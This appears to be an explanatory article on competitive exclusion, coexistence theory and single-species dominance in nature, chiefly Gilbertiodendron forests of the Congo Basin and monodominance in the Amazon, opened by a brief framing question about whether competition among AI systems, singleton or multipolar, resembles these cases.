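# Single-species dominance and competitive takeover in nature, and whether competition among AI systems resembles them

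## How competing species coexist, and when one excludes the others

In most natural communities, many species live together even though they need much the same light, water, food or space. Ecologists call this coexistence, meaning that the competing species persist together and each can recover when it becomes rare. In some tropical forests, though, nearly every large tree belongs to one species. Some introduced animals and plants have pushed out native ones over wide areas, and in a warm summer a few kinds of bacteria can take over a lake. The largest case dates from more than two billion years ago, when bacteria that release oxygen changed the atmosphere.

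People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree over a similar question, and some expect one AI system to spread until it has no rivals. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which could be a single AI. A multipolar outcome is a lasting state in which several AI systems or their owners hold comparable power. Whether the cases from nature bear on this disagreement depends on what produced dominance in each, so this section starts with how ecologists explain competition.

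A hectare of tropical forest with 450 stems more than 10 centimetres thick can hold over 250 tree species, compared with 20 or 30 on a temperate plot of the same size, according to Torti, Coley and Kursar (2001), in *Causes and Consequences of Monodominance in Tropical Lowland Forests*. Yet in some large tracts of tropical forest, such as the *Gilbertiodendron* forests of the Congo Basin, a single species makes up at least 60% of the canopy trees, which ecologists call monodominance. Torti and colleagues complained that explanations of tropical diversity either left such forests out or implied that they should not exist.

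Ecologists once faced the opposite puzzle. The basic theory of competition made a single winner look inevitable, so they had to explain diversity.

### Exclusion in a test tube, diversity in a lake

Competitive exclusion occurs when one competitor disappears because another makes better use of what both need. The Russian biologist G. F. Gause, in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), produced it in the laboratory with two single-celled animals that eat bacteria, *Paramecium aurelia* and the larger *P. caudatum*. He put twenty of each into a tube with 5 cubic centimetres of salt solution and a measured dose of bacteria, which could not multiply there. Each day he spun the tube in a centrifuge, replaced the old liquid with a fresh ration, and removed a tenth of the culture to count and discard. In a refined version of the experiment, doubling the bacteria roughly doubled the population of either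 species. Food was therefore the limiting resource, the one whose shortage sets how many individuals can live.

Grown alone in that version, *P. aurelia* levelled off at 105 units of volume and *P. caudatum* at 64. Grown together, both increased for five days, to about 65 and 25 units respectively, and by then they were eating all the food in the tube. From that point *P. aurelia* could grow only by taking *P. caudatum*'s share of the food, and it did so until *P. caudatum* had disappeared.

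However, the winner depended on conditions in the tube. Waste from the species of bacterium that Gause supplied as food held back *P. caudatum*. In later work without that bacterium, *P. caudatum* multiplied faster, while *P. aurelia* better withstood waste products, so either could win depending on which ability mattered more. The outcome also depended on which species were paired. Macmillan's textbook figure *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?* shows that *P. caudatum* survived alongside a third species, *P. bursaria*, which fed mainly on yeast. Gause thought this was how related species persist in the wild. Nature offers many niches, or sets of conditions and resources to live on, rather than the single niche of a tube, so each species can win in its own.

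In *The Paradox of the Plankton*, the American ecologist G. E. Hutchinson (1961) described a case where competing species seemed to have no way to divide up space or resources. Dozens of species of phytoplankton, the microscopic algae that drift in open water, share a small volume of water stirred by the wind. Nearly all of them live on light, carbon dioxide and the same dissolved minerals. Those minerals run short in summer, so competition should be severe. By the reasoning that explains Gause's test-tube results, one species should have displaced all the others.

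Hutchinson's main answer was that coexistence depends on how long one species takes to replace another relative to how quickly conditions change. If replacement happens long before conditions change, one species excludes the others completely, as in the laboratory. If it takes far longer than the changes do, as with birds and mammals that live for years, the competitors experience the full range of conditions and exclusion can again occur. But if replacement takes about as long as a season, the advantage passes to another species before exclusion is complete. This is the case for algae, whose generations last days or weeks.

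Hutchinson saw a problem with his own answer. In a community that never settles, bad luck should remove species one after another, yet the sediments of Linsley Pond in Connecticut contain the same dominant diatoms (algae with glassy shells) together through centuries or millennia. He considered some additional explanations: algae that live on vitamins other algae leak, predators that hold down one competitor and spare another, and fresh supplies of cells from the lake bed near the shore. Later theorists found a more general mechanism. *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* (2022) attributes coexistence in Hutchinson's seasonal case to the storage effect, in which species respond differently to the same weather and each builds up enough in its good periods to survive its bad ones. Environmental change therefore maintains coexistence only if it favours species when they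 are rare.

Hutchinson did not reject the exclusion principle. Its conclusion follows from its premises, so the coexistence of many species of algae in a lake is evidence that one of the premises fails there, and the next step is to find out which one.

### The Lotka–Volterra model

The premises are easiest to see in the equations that Gause set out to test, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra had developed in the preceding decade. Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019), in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*, write them for two species as:

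dN1/dt = r1·N1·(1 − a11·N1 − a12·N2)

dN2/dt = r2·N2·(1 − a22·N2 − a21·N1)

N1 and N2 are the abundances of the two species, and r1 and r2 are their growth rates without crowding. Each individual of species 1 reduces the growth of its own species by the fraction a11, and each individual of species 2 reduces the growth of species 1 by a12. Similarly, the growth of species 2 falls by a22 for each of its own individuals and by a21 for each individual of species 1.

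When species 2 lives alone, its population stops growing when 1 − a22·N2 = 0, or N2 = 1/a22. Suppose a few individuals of species 1 then arrive, too few to add noticeably to the competition. Setting N1 = 0 and N2 = 1/a22 inside the bracket gives a growth rate per newcomer of r1·(1 − a12/a22), which is positive if a12 is below a22. Species 1 can therefore enter if the residents hold back the newcomers less than they hold back one another. By the same steps, species 2 can enter an established population of species 1 if a21 is below a11. This test of whether a species can increase from rarity when its competitor is already established is called the invasion criterion. If both species pass, each can recover when it becomes rare, so they coexist.

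The growth rates r1 and r2 affect how fast a newcomer spreads, but not whether it spreads.

The ecologist Peter Chesson and his colleagues recast the criterion in terms of two quantities, and Barabás, D’Andrea and Stump (2018), in *Chesson’s coexistence theory*, count the resulting framework among the leading ones in the field. Niche overlap is how far two types limit each other as strongly as they limit themselves:

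ρ = √(a12·a21 / (a11·a22))

The fitness ratio is how much better one competitor is than another overall, once niche differences are set aside:

k1/k2 = √(a21·a22 / (a11·a12))

Chesson's condition for coexistence is that the ratio lies between the overlap and its inverse:

ρ < k1/k2 < 1/ρ

This condition is equivalent to the invasion criterion. Squaring the left-hand inequality and cancelling the shared terms gives a12 < a22, and the right-hand one reduces to a21 < a11. The new form is useful because it shows how large a competitive advantage a niche difference can offset. With an overlap of 0.5, the two species can coexist even if one is nearly twice as competitive as the other. With an overlap of 0.9, the advantage must be less than about 11%, and with complete overlap the margin is zero.

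The niches of Gause's two *Paramecium* species overlapped completely. He calculated that a unit of *P. caudatum* ate 1.64 times as much as a unit of *P. aurelia*, and a unit of *P. aurelia* 0.61 times as much as a unit of *P. caudatum*. The product of these figures is 1, which means an overlap of 1. With the population plateaus he measured, the fitness ratio is also 1, so neither species has an advantage. But Gause removed a tenth of both species each day as a sample, and *P. aurelia*, which multiplied faster, took more than its share of the room this left. Adding a steady loss of that size to the equations gives *P. aurelia* an advantage of 4 to 5%, which is enough to eliminate the other species when their niches coincide.

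Three invented pairs of species show the possible outcomes. In each pair a11 = a22 = 1, so each species settles at an abundance of 1 when alone.

| a12 | a21 | Overlap ρ | Fitness ratio k1/k2 | Inverse 1/ρ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 1.58 | Coexistence |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.77 | 1.55 | 1.29 | Species 1 excludes species 2 |
| 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.25 | 1.04 | 0.80 | Whichever is first stays |

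With coefficients of 0.5 and 0.8, both cross-effects are below 1, so either species can enter a population of the other. They settle at abundances of 0.83 and 0.33. Species 1 is the better competitor by a quarter and makes up 71% of the individuals, but it never excludes species 2.

If a21 rises from 0.8 to 1.2, species 1 excludes species 2. Species 1 can still invade a population of species 2, but a few individuals of species 2 in an established population of species 1 now decline at a rate of 0.2·r2. The ratio is now 1.55, above the upper limit of 1.29 for coexistence.

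With competition coefficients of 1.2 and 1.3, each species harms the other more than itself, so whichever is established first keeps the other out. Ecologists call this a priority effect. The fitness ratio is almost 1, so competitive ability has little effect on the outcome. With equal growth rates, species 1 wins if it starts with more than 40% of the individuals and loses if it starts with less.

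### Two routes to dominance

A species can therefore take over in two ways. Its advantage can be too large for the niche difference to offset. Or its own abundance can improve its conditions or worsen those of its rivals, which is self-reinforcing dominance. Collings, Shoemaker and Diez (2025) show that both can happen in a model of two plants and their soil microbes, in *Environmental context alters plant–soil feedback effects on plant coexistence*.

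In sterile soil, plants A and B coexist because each limits itself more than it limits the other. A limits itself with a strength of 0.060 and B with 0.050, while B limits itself with 0.075 and A with 0.060. Adding a helpful microbe that multiplies wherever A grows reduces A's limit on itself by a third, to 0.040. This is less than A's limit on B, so B can no longer enter a stand of A, and A takes over. If B also gets a microbe of its own, B's limit on itself falls to 0.050, which is less than its limit on A. Then neither plant can enter a stand of the other, and whichever arrives first keeps the site.

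The fitness ratio calculated from these coefficients is 1.02 in sterile soil, 1.25 with one helper and 1.02 with two. The overlap rises from 0.82 to 1.00 to 1.22 across the same three cases. So a nearly even match can end in complete dominance by one plant, and the dominant plant need not be the better one. The outcome also changed with the environment. When Collings and colleagues let conditions gradually turn both helpers into parasites, the same two plants went from a priority effect to exclusion by A to coexistence.

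Ecologists can tell these routes apart in the field by whether small groups can spread. A type with a large advantage can spread from a few individuals surrounded by its rival. A type that depends on self-reinforcement needs a big enough patch to begin with, or a disaster that clears the rival away. Recovery also differs. A species excluded by a superior competitor fails each time it returns until conditions change, whereas under a priority effect, one catastrophe at the right moment can let the excluded species take over the site permanently.

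Experiments with microbes have found both patterns, though seldom in pure form. *Species interactions constrain adaptation and preserve ecological stability* reports that, in pairs of a yeast and a bacterium, fitness differences accounted for 48% of the variation in how stably the two coexisted, and niche differences for under 9%. This suggests that coexistence breaks down more often because one species is fitter than because their niches are too similar, at least in this pair. However, the measure of fitness was crude, since it was only the ratio of the populations that each species reached alone. Among gut bacteria, *Experimental evaluation of ecological principles* describes strains of *Akkermansia muciniphila*, which is confined to the mucus layer, that excluded one another. Strains of *Bacteroides vulgatus*, which has a more varied habitat, coexisted, and arriving first gave a strain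 higher numbers without excluding the others.

The equations so far leave out chance. A newcomer with a positive growth rate may still die out while it is rare. If each founder's line has a 90% chance of eventual extinction, a single founder has a 10% chance of establishing a population, ten founders have about a 65% chance, and fifty almost always succeed. Chance alone can also end coexistence between established species, even when the equations class it as stable. Badali and Zilman (2020) studied how this depends on niche overlap in *Effects of niche overlap on coexistence, fixation and invasion*.

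The invasion test has more serious limits when a community has more than two species. Even if every species can invade, the community can still collapse, because a successful invasion may cause further extinctions. Species can also persist together even though some could not return if they were lost. For these reasons, Song and colleagues argue that no simple invasion test can determine whether many species will coexist. Even for two species, *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (2024) notes that mutual invasion is sufficient for coexistence but, outside simple models, not necessary, because a species that fails to invade when scarce may succeed when it arrives in large numbers.

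Overlap and fitness are also not independent. Only a21 changed between the first two rows of the table, but both quantities rose. Song and colleagues recommend treating them as summaries of an outcome and looking for causes in what the species eat, shade or poison. The same caution applies when using the two terms for anything other than plants and microbes. The invasion criterion is easier to apply elsewhere, because it requires only definitions of "rare" and "established".

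### Measuring dominance

A threshold such as 60% is easy to apply but leaves out everything below the top species. A fuller measure is the effective number of types, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. Ten equally common species have an effective number of ten. If a stand has one species at 60% and forty others at 1% each, the squares add up to 0.36 + 40 × 0.0001 = 0.364, and the effective number is about 2.7, even though the stand contains 41 species. With one species at 90% and ten at 1%, the sum is 0.811 and the effective number is about 1.2. The measure gives rare types little weight, so it suits questions about who holds most of the resources but is a poor guide to whether the losers have survived.

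The effective number of species also depends on whether abundance is measured by volume or by head count. On the fifth day of Gause's experiment, *P. aurelia* made up 72% of the living volume. One *P. aurelia* had only about 0.43 times the volume of one *P. caudatum*, so *P. aurelia* made up about 86% of the individuals. The effective number was therefore 1.7 by volume and 1.3 by count.

A share on one date is a poor guide to the future. That 72% share was a stage on the way to total exclusion, whereas species 1 in the first row of the table holds 71% and will hold it indefinitely. To tell the two situations apart, one has to know whether the smaller party would recover if it became even rarer.

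One lasting single-species stand is enough to disprove the claim that competition in the tropics always leaves many species. Testing the weaker claim that it usually does would require a survey of how much forest is monodominant. In the model above, coexistence depends on the values of four coefficients, so the model does not guarantee either coexistence or exclusion. Hutchinson's plankton are also a counterexample to the idea that competition for the same resources must leave one winner. A single forest or lake cannot show how often competition leaves one winner.

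## Gilbertiodendron forests of the Congo Basin

*Gilbertiodendron dewevrei* is a tall tree of the legume family that grows in Central Africa, from Nigeria to the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). Where it dominates, it makes up 63–90% of the canopy trees in fairly uniform blocks of up to several thousand hectares, according to Glick, Umunay and colleagues (2023), in *The spatial propagation and increasing dominance of Gilbertiodendron dewevrei (Fabaceae)*. Mixed forest, in which no species dominates, surrounds these stands, often with a sharp border. Young *Gilbertiodendron* trees grow up beneath the old ones, so the species can stay dominant for more than one generation.

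*Gilbertiodendron dewevrei* is more dominant by basal area, the combined cross-section of the trunks, than by number of stems. For *Functional community structure of African monodominant Gilbertiodendron dewevrei forest* (2016), Kearsley, Verbeeck and colleagues measured every tree thicker than 10 centimetres in five one-hectare plots at Yangambi in the central DRC. *Gilbertiodendron* had 65% of the basal area but only 24% of the stems. The effective number of species was 8.4, against 21.2 in mixed forest nearby. Weighting the species by basal area instead, using the shares the paper lists for the stands, gives an effective number of about 2.3. One species accounts for most of the wood and takes most of the light, above a fairly varied layer of smaller trees.

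### How the adult trees change the forest floor

Between 1995 and 1997, Torti and colleagues compared *Gilbertiodendron* stands with neighbouring mixed forest in the Ituri Forest of the north-eastern DRC. They think the tree's dominance reinforces itself because adult trees change the forest floor in ways that make it hard for seedlings to survive, and *Gilbertiodendron* seedlings tolerate those conditions better than most.

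The most direct change is deeper shade. Torti and colleagues placed one light sensor above the canopy and two on the ground at five sites in each kind of forest. On average, 0.57% of full sunlight reached the floor of the stands, compared with 1.15% in the mixed forest. Earlier measurements in other temperate and tropical forests ranged from 1.0% to 3.8%. Light in the stands was also more even, with only weak flecks of sun. The stands have fewer and smaller canopy gaps, which disadvantages species that need a gap at some stage of life.

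Leaf litter was also almost three times as deep and as heavy in the Gilbertiodendron stands as in the mixed forest. About the same amount fell in both over ten weeks, so the difference probably came from slower decay in the stands. A leaf took an average of 7.1 months to disappear in the stands and 3.2 months in the mixed forest, calculated by dividing the litter on the ground by the rate at which new litter fell. Civil war cut the measurements short, so they don't cover the dry season, when some mixed-forest trees shed their leaves.

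To test whether the leaves themselves were slow to decay, Torti and colleagues put *Gilbertiodendron* and mixed-forest leaves in separate mesh bags and laid bags of each kind in both forests. Over ten weeks, both kinds decayed two to three times as fast in the mixed forest as in the *Gilbertiodendron* stands. Within each forest, they decayed at about the same rate, so the difference came from the forest rather than the leaves. Decay may be slower in the stands because they have fewer of the small animals that break up litter. Two surveys in the stands found 2,440 of these animals, while two in the mixed forest found 11,492.

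Leaves from a lone *Gilbertiodendron* decay quickly in mixed forest, so a tree starting a new stand probably cannot build up deep litter by itself. At least this part of the mechanism seems to need a group of trees.

Slow decay should delay the return of nutrients to the soil. Torti and colleagues buried bags of resin that captures ammonium and nitrate, the forms of nitrogen that roots take up most readily. The bags in the Gilbertiodendron stands collected about a third as much as those in the mixed forest.

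A seedling in a stand therefore has little light, little nitrogen and a thick layer of leaves between it and the soil. *Gilbertiodendron* seeds weigh 18.2 grams when dry, more than those of any other shade-tolerant species studied at Ituri, and the food stored in them can sustain a seedling as it grows through the litter and during its first months in the dark. Its saplings can then persist in the shade until an old tree dies. Over ten years, they survived better than saplings of *Julbernardia seretii*, another legume tree that dominates patches of the forest.

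Poor dispersal, usually a handicap, also helps the species dominate. The pods burst and throw the seeds only about 3 metres beyond the edge of the parent's crown, so most seeds land where adults have already made conditions hard for other species. However, this short range means that a stand can expand only slowly.

Torti and colleagues measured the shade, litter and nitrogen, but they mostly inferred their effects on competing seedlings, using studies from other forests and a preliminary trial in which one small-seeded species established poorly in *Gilbertiodendron* litter. They did not clear the litter or open the canopy to see whether other trees would come in. They did have evidence against the idea that the tree dominates because it escapes its enemies. Animals eat many of its seeds, and its young leaves suffer more damage than those of any other species surveyed at Ituri.

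### Soil, water and nutrients

A simpler explanation would be that the stands grow on soil that suits this one tree. Peh, Sonké and colleagues tested this in the Dja Faunal Reserve in Cameroon, more than 1,000 kilometres west of Ituri (*Soil Does Not Explain Monodominance in a Central African Tropical Forest*, 2011). They paired three one-hectare plots in separate stands with three in mixed forest 450 to 820 metres away, and sampled the soil at five depths down to 2 metres. They found no significant difference in texture, acidity, carbon, nitrogen, phosphorus or any of the metals they measured.

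A comparison of only three pairs of plots could easily miss a modest difference. Still, the topsoil held 0.15% nitrogen in the stands and 0.16% in the mixed forest, which seems hard to reconcile with the threefold gap at Ituri. The likely reason, according to Kearsley and colleagues, is that Peh and colleagues measured total nitrogen, including nitrogen bound in organic matter and fungi that plants cannot readily use. The resin at Ituri captured only the available nitrogen, so both results could be right.

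The leaves at Yangambi also suggest a shortage. Species that grow in both kinds of forest had 30.5 milligrams of nitrogen per gram of leaf in the stands, while the average for the whole mixed forest was 32.2. Available phosphorus in the top 30 centimetres of soil was 6.3 milligrams per kilogram in the stands and 8.6 in the mixed forest, although this difference was only marginally significant.

Kearsley and colleagues also found signs that water supply matters to *Gilbertiodendron*. Its water-carrying vessels averaged 216 micrometres across, about twice the width of those in other trees of the stands, and its leaf chemistry suggested that it loses water freely. It should therefore do well beside streams, where all the Yangambi stands were, and poorly in a drought. But none of the mixed-forest plots was near a stream, so the study cannot separate the effects of the streams from those of the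 dominant tree. Heimpel, Ahrends and colleagues (2024) point out in *Floristic and structural distinctness of monodominant Gilbertiodendron dewevrei forest* that the species also forms stands on dry upland sites. Water may limit where stands can grow, but it does not explain why one species takes over there.

In *A Question of Time*, Jefferson Hall describes a 2020 study in which he and his colleagues explain *Gilbertiodendron*'s dominance mainly by nutrients and light. They sampled soil across 8,400 square kilometres of the Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic, and found the stands on infertile ground. They argue that fungi on the tree's roots let it draw nitrogen and phosphorus directly from organic matter, so it outcompetes other trees where nutrients are scarce. They also grew seedlings under a range of light levels, and *Gilbertiodendron* did as well as or better than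 nearly all the other species, even in full sun.

The seedling result weakens the idea that *Gilbertiodendron* needs its own shade to become dominant. A species that grows well in the open could take over a roadside or a large gap without adult trees shading it first. This makes *Gilbertiodendron* look more like a superior competitor, although established adults could still strengthen its advantage.

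The soil evidence is harder to interpret, because poor soil could be a cause or an effect of the stands. Centuries of slow decay might lower the available nitrogen under a stand that began on ordinary ground. Repeated sampling on both sides of an advancing border could settle this, unlike a comparison of soils today, because it would show whether nutrients fall before or after the trees arrive.

### Heavy seeds and alternative states

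A computer model suggests that seed traits could explain much of single-species dominance. *How natural monocultures evolve in the rainforest* (iDiv, 2016) reports that Martin Kazmierczak, Pia Backmann and colleagues simulated 10,000 hectares of forest with eight tree species scattered at random. They ran the model in one-year steps and varied how far seeds travelled, how heavy they were and how often trees died. After 10,000 simulated years, single-species clusters began to appear. These clusters grew and lasted if their species put about 50% more energy into its seeds than its competitors did, even though the competitors' lighter seeds travelled further.

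The model produced clusters without a special soil. It is less clear whether heavy seeds are enough in a real forest, because Backmann also named greater shade tolerance as a condition for success. Dropping seeds close to the parent is a disadvantage unless the seedlings can survive there. The model therefore supports the part of Torti and colleagues' explanation about seeds and saplings, but does not show how much the litter and nitrogen add.

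Another possibility is that the same ground can support more than one lasting kind of forest. Which kind a site has would then depend on its history, as in a priority effect. Katembo, Libalah and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Stable Dominance States in the Congo Basin Forests*, looked for signs of this in 30 one-hectare plots spread over 260 square kilometres east of Kisangani, in the DRC. The plots fell into three groups, whose leading species were *Gilbertiodendron*, *Julbernardia seretii* and *Petersianthus macrocarpus*. The main differences in species composition had no significant relationship with soil or topography.

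Katembo and colleagues then compared trees thicker than 60 centimetres, which form the canopy, with smaller ones. If one species were replacing another, the incoming species should already be common among the smaller trees. Instead, each leading species was most common among the smaller trees in forests where it was also common in the canopy. They took this as a sign that each kind of forest maintains itself.

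The evidence is suggestive but limited. Only five plots belonged to the *Gilbertiodendron* group, and the species never exceeded 39.1% of the stems in any plot, although its share was higher among the canopy trees. A single survey also cannot show whether a forest is stable or changing over many centuries. Katembo and colleagues accept that very slow succession, or disturbance by people long ago, could have produced the same pattern.

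### Slow borders and old stands

Glick and colleagues tracked the boundary between the two forests in three 10-hectare plots at Ituri, where teams had mapped and measured every stem at least 1 centimetre thick in 1994–96, 2001–02 and 2007. They drew the edge of a stand as a contour line along which *Gilbertiodendron* reached a set basal area per hectare, and compared the line's position in the first and last surveys.

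The stands advanced into the mixed forest by an average of 0.31 metres a year, compared with an average of about 1 metre a year for forest edges advancing into savanna elsewhere in Africa. In the plot with the youngest patches, the area inside the contour grew from 11.4% to 15.1%, while in the most heavily dominated plot it barely changed, from 82.1% to 82.4%. Glick and colleagues divided the borders into 20 sections by compass direction, and 15 of them moved outwards. Eight sections advanced and two retreated by a statistically significant amount. In one plot, no section moved significantly.

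The average has a margin of error of 0.3 metres, so it is only just above zero. The choice of contour was partly subjective, and the estimate is biased because no stand could appear to grow beyond the edge of its plot. For comparison, iDiv gives a spread of about 100 metres in 200 to 300 years, or 0.33 to 0.5 metres a year.

At 0.31 metres a year, a border would take about 3,200 years to move one kilometre. A circular block of 3,000 hectares has a radius of about 3.1 kilometres, so it would take about 10,000 years to grow from a single point at this rate.

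The measured rate is hard to reconcile with the charcoal record from Ituri, because a border moving at that rate would cover only about 620 metres in 2,000 years. Charcoal of about that age contains wood of *Julbernardia* and *Cynometra*, another common tree there, but no *Gilbertiodendron*. Torti and colleagues concluded that *Gilbertiodendron* forests may come and go, since the climate had not changed markedly at that time.

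Several things could explain the gap. Many small stands could have grown together, as seems to be happening in one of the Ituri plots, with a clump of *Gilbertiodendron* expanding between two larger patches. The trees could have spread faster in the past. Or stands could have existed all along in places where nobody has found charcoal, since charcoal shows only what burned at the sampled spots.

A stand can also last for millennia without expanding steadily. Carolina Tovar and colleagues (2019) studied fossil pollen in mud from the edge of a stand in Nouabalé-Ndoki National Park, in the Republic of the Congo. *Gilbertiodendron* has dominated the site for at least 2,700 years, according to the Royal Botanic Garden Edinburgh, where one of the researchers works. The patch is only a few hundred metres wide. If its borders had moved outwards at the Ituri rate all that time, each would have moved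 more than 800 metres, and the patch would now be over 1.6 kilometres across. Soil or water may have stopped the trees from spreading, or advances and retreats may have cancelled out.

The moving borders at Ituri show that *Gilbertiodendron* can spread from an established stand, but they do not show whether a few isolated trees could do the same. Glick and colleagues cite theoretical work in which a patch can grow only above a critical size. They think this size is quite small for *Gilbertiodendron*, because small patches in their plots were expanding. If so, the tree comes close to passing the invasion criterion in mixed forest, and short seed dispersal may be the main reason it has not spread further. Planting groups of different sizes in mixed forest would test this directly.

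### What survives inside the stands

Other trees persist even where *Gilbertiodendron* is most dominant. In *Mixed-Forest Species Establishment in a Monodominant Forest in Central Africa*, Peh, Sonké and colleagues (2014) counted the trees thicker than 10 centimetres in the six plots at Dja. The 3 hectares of *Gilbertiodendron* forest contained 71 species, compared with 198 in the same area of mixed forest, and 58 species occurred in both. The 70 species other than *Gilbertiodendron* made up about 19% of the stems in its stands. Ten species had trunks at least 40 centimetres thick in both kinds of forest, so some competitors grow large inside the stands.

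The other species growing in Gilbertiodendron stands tended to have dense wood and to be common in the mixed forest nearby, where they averaged 4.2 trees per hectare, against 1.1 for species missing from the stands. For a given abundance and wood density, the odds of growing in the stands were about five times as high for shade-tolerant species as for those that need strong light. This fits the idea that deep shade filters out competitors, although the survey did not test shade separately from the other conditions in a stand.

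When the team returned after eight years, the stands had gained five species and lost two. Fifteen trees of the minor species had died and 25 new ones had reached 10 centimetres, so these species were not dwindling. However, they may depend on seeds from the neighbouring mixed forest, which would explain why their abundance there predicted their presence in the stands so well. The mixed forest would then act as a refuge where displaced types survive, and some minor species might disappear from the stands without it.

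The loss of diversity also varies by region. At Ituri, earlier surveys found an average of 56 species per hectare in the stands and 68 in the mixed forest, a much smaller gap than at Dja. Peh and colleagues suggest that this is because Ituri's mixed forest has fewer species and each has more trees, which gives it a better chance of establishing in a stand.

Some plants seem to do better under *Gilbertiodendron*. Heimpel and colleagues studied the Sangha Trinational, a group of protected areas where Cameroon, the Central African Republic and the Republic of the Congo meet, and where *Gilbertiodendron* stands make up about 11% of the vegetation. Across 93 plots, samples of 20 trees contained an average of 8.4 species in the stands and 15.2 in mixed forest. The two forests still differed in composition when the researchers excluded *Gilbertiodendron* from the comparison, so its presence doesn't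 account for the whole difference.

The researchers also examined 3,557 dried specimens of plants ranging from trees to herbs and climbers. From these and the plot data, they identified 56 species, including *Gilbertiodendron* itself, that occur in the stands more often than expected. The evidence is strong for some, such as a parasitic shrub with 90% of its specimens from the stands, but weaker for others, with only two of five specimens from the stands. Botanists have collected seven more species in this region only under *Gilbertiodendron*, but two to five specimens of each are too few to tell whether they grow only there.

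## Why single-species dominance is rare in tropical forests

Forests dominated by one species, like those of *Gilbertiodendron*, are rare in the Amazon. ter Steege, Henkel and colleagues (2019), in *Rarity of monodominance in hyperdiverse Amazonian forests*, looked for them in 1,946 inventory plots containing 5,029 tree species. They called a plot monodominant if one species made up at least half of the trees thicker than 10 centimetres. Fifty plots (2.6%) qualified, and only 19 passed the traditional threshold of 60%. In 82% of the plots, no species made up more than a fifth of the trees.

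If one species makes up more than half the trees in a plot, the effective number of species is below four, no matter how many other species grow there. If no species makes up more than a fifth of the trees, the effective number is at least five and usually much higher.

Only 26 of the 5,029 species ever dominated a plot by making up at least half its trees, and 97% never made up a fifth. The 26 belong to 12 plant families. Seven are legumes, like *Gilbertiodendron*, but chance alone could explain that many, since the plots contain 780 legume species.

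The count depends on where botanists put their plots. If they looked for diverse forest, they would have missed dominated stands, as ter Steege and colleagues acknowledge. Some teams, however, set up plots to study dominance. Ter Steege and colleagues believe that most plots were chosen without regard to dominance, but several trees known to dominate stands in Guyana and neighbouring countries are missing from the 26. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, so the choice of plots is probably the larger source of uncertainty.

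Counting stems also misses some stands dominated by one species. *Dicymbe corymbosa*, a legume tree of Guyana, can have fewer than 60% of the stems in a plot but 80–90% of the basal area. The *Gilbertiodendron* plots at Yangambi would not have qualified as dominated by stem count either. Most of the Amazon records lack trunk diameters, so dominance could not be measured by basal area instead.

### What the dominant Amazon trees have in common

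One explanation is that competitive exclusion finishes only where disturbance doesn't interrupt it. When a large tree falls, light reaches the ground and lets in pioneers, fast-growing species that need sun. Without such gaps, the best competitor should eventually take over. Ter Steege and colleagues used the share of pioneers in each plot as a sign of past disturbance. The monodominant plots all had very few pioneers, but plots with many pioneers were scarce overall. After the researchers resampled the data to account for this, the relationship between pioneer share and monodominance was no longer statistically significant.

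Seed weight and wood density had little effect. On average, dominance was highest among species with very low or very high values of either trait, so dominance does not generally require the heavy seeds that help *Gilbertiodendron*. Dominant species were also no more likely than expected by chance to belong to genera that obtain nitrogen through root bacteria or accumulate aluminium.

Resprouting was the only trait significantly linked to dominance. A resprouting tree grows new stems from its base or roots without first being damaged. When the main stem dies, another replaces it, so the same individual can keep its place indefinitely. However, the link comes from two genera, *Dicymbe* and *Spirotropis*, and only five genera in the data resprout this way. Resprouting may help these trees, but it cannot explain most dominated stands.

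*Dicymbe* is also an ectomycorrhizal tree, meaning fungi sheathe its roots and can take nutrients directly from leaf litter. It was the only one of ten ectomycorrhizal genera in the data to dominate a plot. That 10% rate is higher than the rate among the other genera, which was below 3%, but a single case could easily be chance. The trees missing from the 26 include several ectomycorrhizal ones, so the survey is weak evidence against a role for the fungi.

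Forest type accounted for 28% of the variation in dominance between plots, while location within the Amazon accounted for 3%. Dominance was highest in the forest types that cover the least ground: swamps (1.7% of the region), white-sand forest (4.6%) and seasonally flooded forest (about 10%). Nearly all the rest is *terra firme*, upland forest that does not flood, which had the lowest typical dominance.

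The proposed explanation relies on a trade-off in which trees that cope well with one soil compete poorly on another. Each soil type therefore has largely its own set of species. A small, scattered habitat supports fewer species, so any one of them has a better chance of becoming dominant locally.

But the small habitats are also the harsh ones. Swamp soils hold little oxygen, and white sand is dry and poor in nutrients. A palm might dominate a swamp because the swamp is small or because few trees tolerate waterlogged roots, and the survey data are not enough to tell which. Neither reason easily explains the dominance of *Gilbertiodendron*, which also dominates large areas of upland.

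### Why seedlings usually fail near their parents

On ordinary soil, common tree species lose more of their seedlings to insects and disease than rare ones do. Insects and soil pathogens that specialise in one species build up around its adults, so its seedlings are more likely to die there, while seedlings of other species survive and take the space. As a species becomes more common, more of its seeds land near its own adults and its losses rise. Ecologists call this the Janzen–Connell hypothesis. In the Lotka–Volterra model, these insects and pathogens increase a11, the harm that species 1 does to itself, which makes it easier for species 2 to enter its stands.

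Some root fungi could help a single tree species dominate. Most tropical trees have arbuscular fungi, which grow inside the roots and depend on other microbes to release nutrients from dead leaves. Ectomycorrhizal fungi partner with 6% or less of tropical tree species, according to the University of Illinois' *Fungi are at the root of tropical forest diversity*. These fungi form a sheath around root tips that may keep pathogens out, and fungi specific to one tree species may build up around adult trees and help their seedlings. Adults might also feed seedlings through a shared fungal network. All of these effects would lower a11, the strength of competition within the species.

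The fungi could also take nitrogen from litter before other microbes release it. The host tree would get some of this nitrogen, and trees with arbuscular fungi would get less. That would increase a21, the harm the dominant species does to its rivals. If a21 rises above a11, the harm it does to itself, other species can no longer enter the stand, and dominance reinforces itself.

In *An ectomycorrhizal nitrogen economy facilitates monodominance* (2016), Adriana Corrales, James Dalling and colleagues tested these possibilities on *Oreomunnea mexicana*, a tree of the walnut family, in the mountains of western Panama. The species makes up as much as 70% of the individuals in its stands, according to Corrales's *Ectomycorrhizal associations in tropical montane forest* (2016). Its seedlings suffered more from pathogens in soil from under their own species than in soil from under other trees, although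 the researchers had expected them to grow best in their own species' soil. Seedlings cut off from the fungi of neighbouring *Oreomunnea* trees grew better than those that stayed connected.

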